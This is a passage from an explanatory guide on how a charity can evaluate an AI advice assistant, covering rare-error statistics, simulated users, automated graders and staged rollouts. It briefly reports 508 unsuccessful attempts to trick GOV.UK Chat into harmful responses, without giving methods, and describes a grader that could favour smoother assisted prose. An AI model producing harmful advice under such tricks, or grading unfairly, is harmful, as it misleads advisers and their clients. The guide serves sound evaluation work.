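The rule also needs to reflect how much improvement would justify the cost. Suppose the trial finds the hoped-for rise from 70% to 80%, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points for the increase. That passes the first condition, but a charity that needs at least five points to justify the subscription can't yet be sure it is getting them.

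### Errors too rare for a trial

The worst errors are too rare for a trial to find. If one case in 1,000 involved a severe error, a group of 566 cases would probably contain none. The third condition therefore uses a separate set of test questions.

If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. If 3,000 tests produce no severe errors, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. One severe error would raise that limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

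An assistant that passes every test could still cause harm in use. A charity whose advisers ask it 40,000 questions a year could get up to 40 severe errors, though the advisers would catch some. The Government Digital Service reports that none of 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate or harmful response succeeded. If those attempts are typical, the true success rate could be as high as 0.6%.

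The 3,000 test questions should all be different. Asking 300 questions ten times each gives much less information, because the assistant may get the same question right every time. The charity can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating on dangerous subjects. If severe errors can happen only in the tenth of enquiries that involve deadlines, debts or evictions, then 3,000 tests on those subjects without a severe error suggest a rate of at most about 1 in 10,000 across all enquiries.

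If the charity can't show that the risk is low enough, it can still use the assistant for all but the most dangerous questions. Gosciak and colleagues suggest this restriction for questions with the greatest consequences for clients.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

The trial takes a lot of work, so developers often have one language model play the user while another acts as the assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by giving the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. This 14-point difference is larger than the improvement the charity hopes to find.

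The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave all their details at the start, stayed polite and seldom complained when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Telling one simulator to behave more like a person improved some of its habits but made it less humanlike overall.

Other studies have found similar problems:

- Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, a serious flaw for a charity with a diverse staff.
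- In *KnowSim* (2026), basic simulated users ended conversations about maths after 3.1 turns on average because they were satisfied too soon. People took 8.6.
- *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that the best ordinary assistant playing a user passed a test of naturalness 10% of the time. A model trained for the role passed 72% of the time, still well short of real conversations.

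Simulators do better at ranking assistants than at predicting how often one will succeed. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gave simulators profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles. The simulators' ratings of assistants correlated with people's at about 0.7, on both maths tutoring and document writing. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 search systems by a simulator's satisfaction, and its ranking agreed with that of the US standards institute NIST on roughly five pairs in six. However, a model that judged the search results without playing a user did about as well, so the agreement came from the simulator's skill at grading rather than from its behaving like a person.

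Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, which raised the correlation between its results and people's by more than 20 points on new questions. The charity could use simulators to reject weak assistants and find obvious faults before the trial. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend testing broadly on simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

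### Automated graders

Grading is the most time-consuming part of the plan. At ten minutes per case, two specialists who each grade all 1,740 cases in the main trial would need about 580 hours in total. A language model could grade them in an afternoon, but its mistakes would distort the result.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that recognises 90% of correct answers but also accepts 30% of wrong ones. With this grader, advisers who were right 70% of the time would score 72%, and those who were right 80% of the time would score 78%. The real improvement of 10 points would look like 6, so the charity would need about 810 cases per group to detect it instead of 290.

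The distortion can be corrected if specialists also grade some of the answers, to find out how often the model is wrong. The formula is

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. For the 78%, this gives (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 80%.

A model that grades poorly may not save specialists any work. To estimate an accuracy of about 70% to within five points, they could grade about 320 answers themselves. With this grader, they would have to grade about 540 to measure its errors, even if the model graded an unlimited number. With a grader that was right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, they would need to grade only about 105.

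The grader could also favour one group. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct advice from both groups, but accepts 30% of wrong advice from unaided advisers and 40% of wrong advice written with the assistant, because the prose is smoother. If both groups were right 70% of the time, it would score the unaided group at 72% and the assisted group at 75%, even though they were equally accurate. Specialists therefore need to check a sample from every group.

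Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, used as a grader, rated the customer-service assistant as far more humanlike than the people who had used it did, but was slightly harsher about whether it had completed the task. A simple automatic check of the final database matched people's views no better. Customers considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Customers can also be wrong, for example if they are pleased with a refund that company policy doesn't allow.

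### Records of real use

A pilot produces useful records with little extra work. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* describes a debt charity's test of more than 500 letters drafted by AI. Advisers considered over 45% ready to send and another 47% needed only small changes, which took less than two or three minutes per letter. These figures give a good idea of the time saved, but a letter counts as ready to send if the adviser overlooks an error in it.

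Conversation logs like those Biswas and Lin studied have the same limitation, because they don't show whether an answer was right. For the charity, logs are most useful for finding new kinds of questions to add to the test and for noticing when advisers stop using the assistant.

Releasing the assistant in stages limits the damage while the charity learns. *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, from the UK government's AI unit, describes a sequence that starts with tests of the outputs, then gathers users' feedback and finally runs trials where possible. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over its pilots, and the team changed it to ask users to clarify ambiguous questions after noticing that some got no answer. But a pilot without a comparison group can't show that people would have done worse without the assistant.

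The charity can fix this by choosing at random which offices get the assistant first. The other offices serve as the comparison group until they get it too. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering this design, and also suggests giving everyone access but randomly choosing who gets encouragement or training.

### When the model changes every month

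A trial might take months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. The charity can ask the supplier to keep the tested version available, but will eventually have to move to a new one.

It doesn't have to start again each time. The test questions and the graders' notes still apply, so the charity can run the questions on the new model in a day and compare the two versions' errors. What it has learned about its advisers also remains useful for a while. Gosciak and colleagues deliberately varied their chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% so that the results would stay relevant as models improved. On their 35 difficult questions, caseworkers got 73% right after a right suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one, so a chatbot with accuracy *a* should lead to a final accuracy of about

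73% × a + 18.5% × (1 − a).

Raising the chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise the caseworkers' accuracy from about 62% to 68%. Across the whole test, caseworkers whose chatbots were 80% to 93% accurate got 73% right, only three points less than those whose chatbots were nearly perfect, because people often rejected good suggestions. A charity whose advisers do the same may gain more by helping them recognise right answers than by rushing to install each new model.

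The prediction fails if the new model changes how people respond. A warmer manner or longer explanations might persuade advisers to accept more of its wrong answers, even if it gives fewer of them. The charity should repeat the exercise with prepared cases whenever the assistant's style changes noticeably. This needn't take long, since Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on each of their 45 questions, or about half an hour in all.

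Full trials can also be short. According to Stanford Law School, the Caddy pilot in six Citizens Advice offices took four to six weeks. The charity could run the test questions after every update, the prepared cases a few times a year, and a new trial only when the task, the advisers or the assistant has changed substantially. Each report should name the exact model version, so that readers don't apply its results to a later one.
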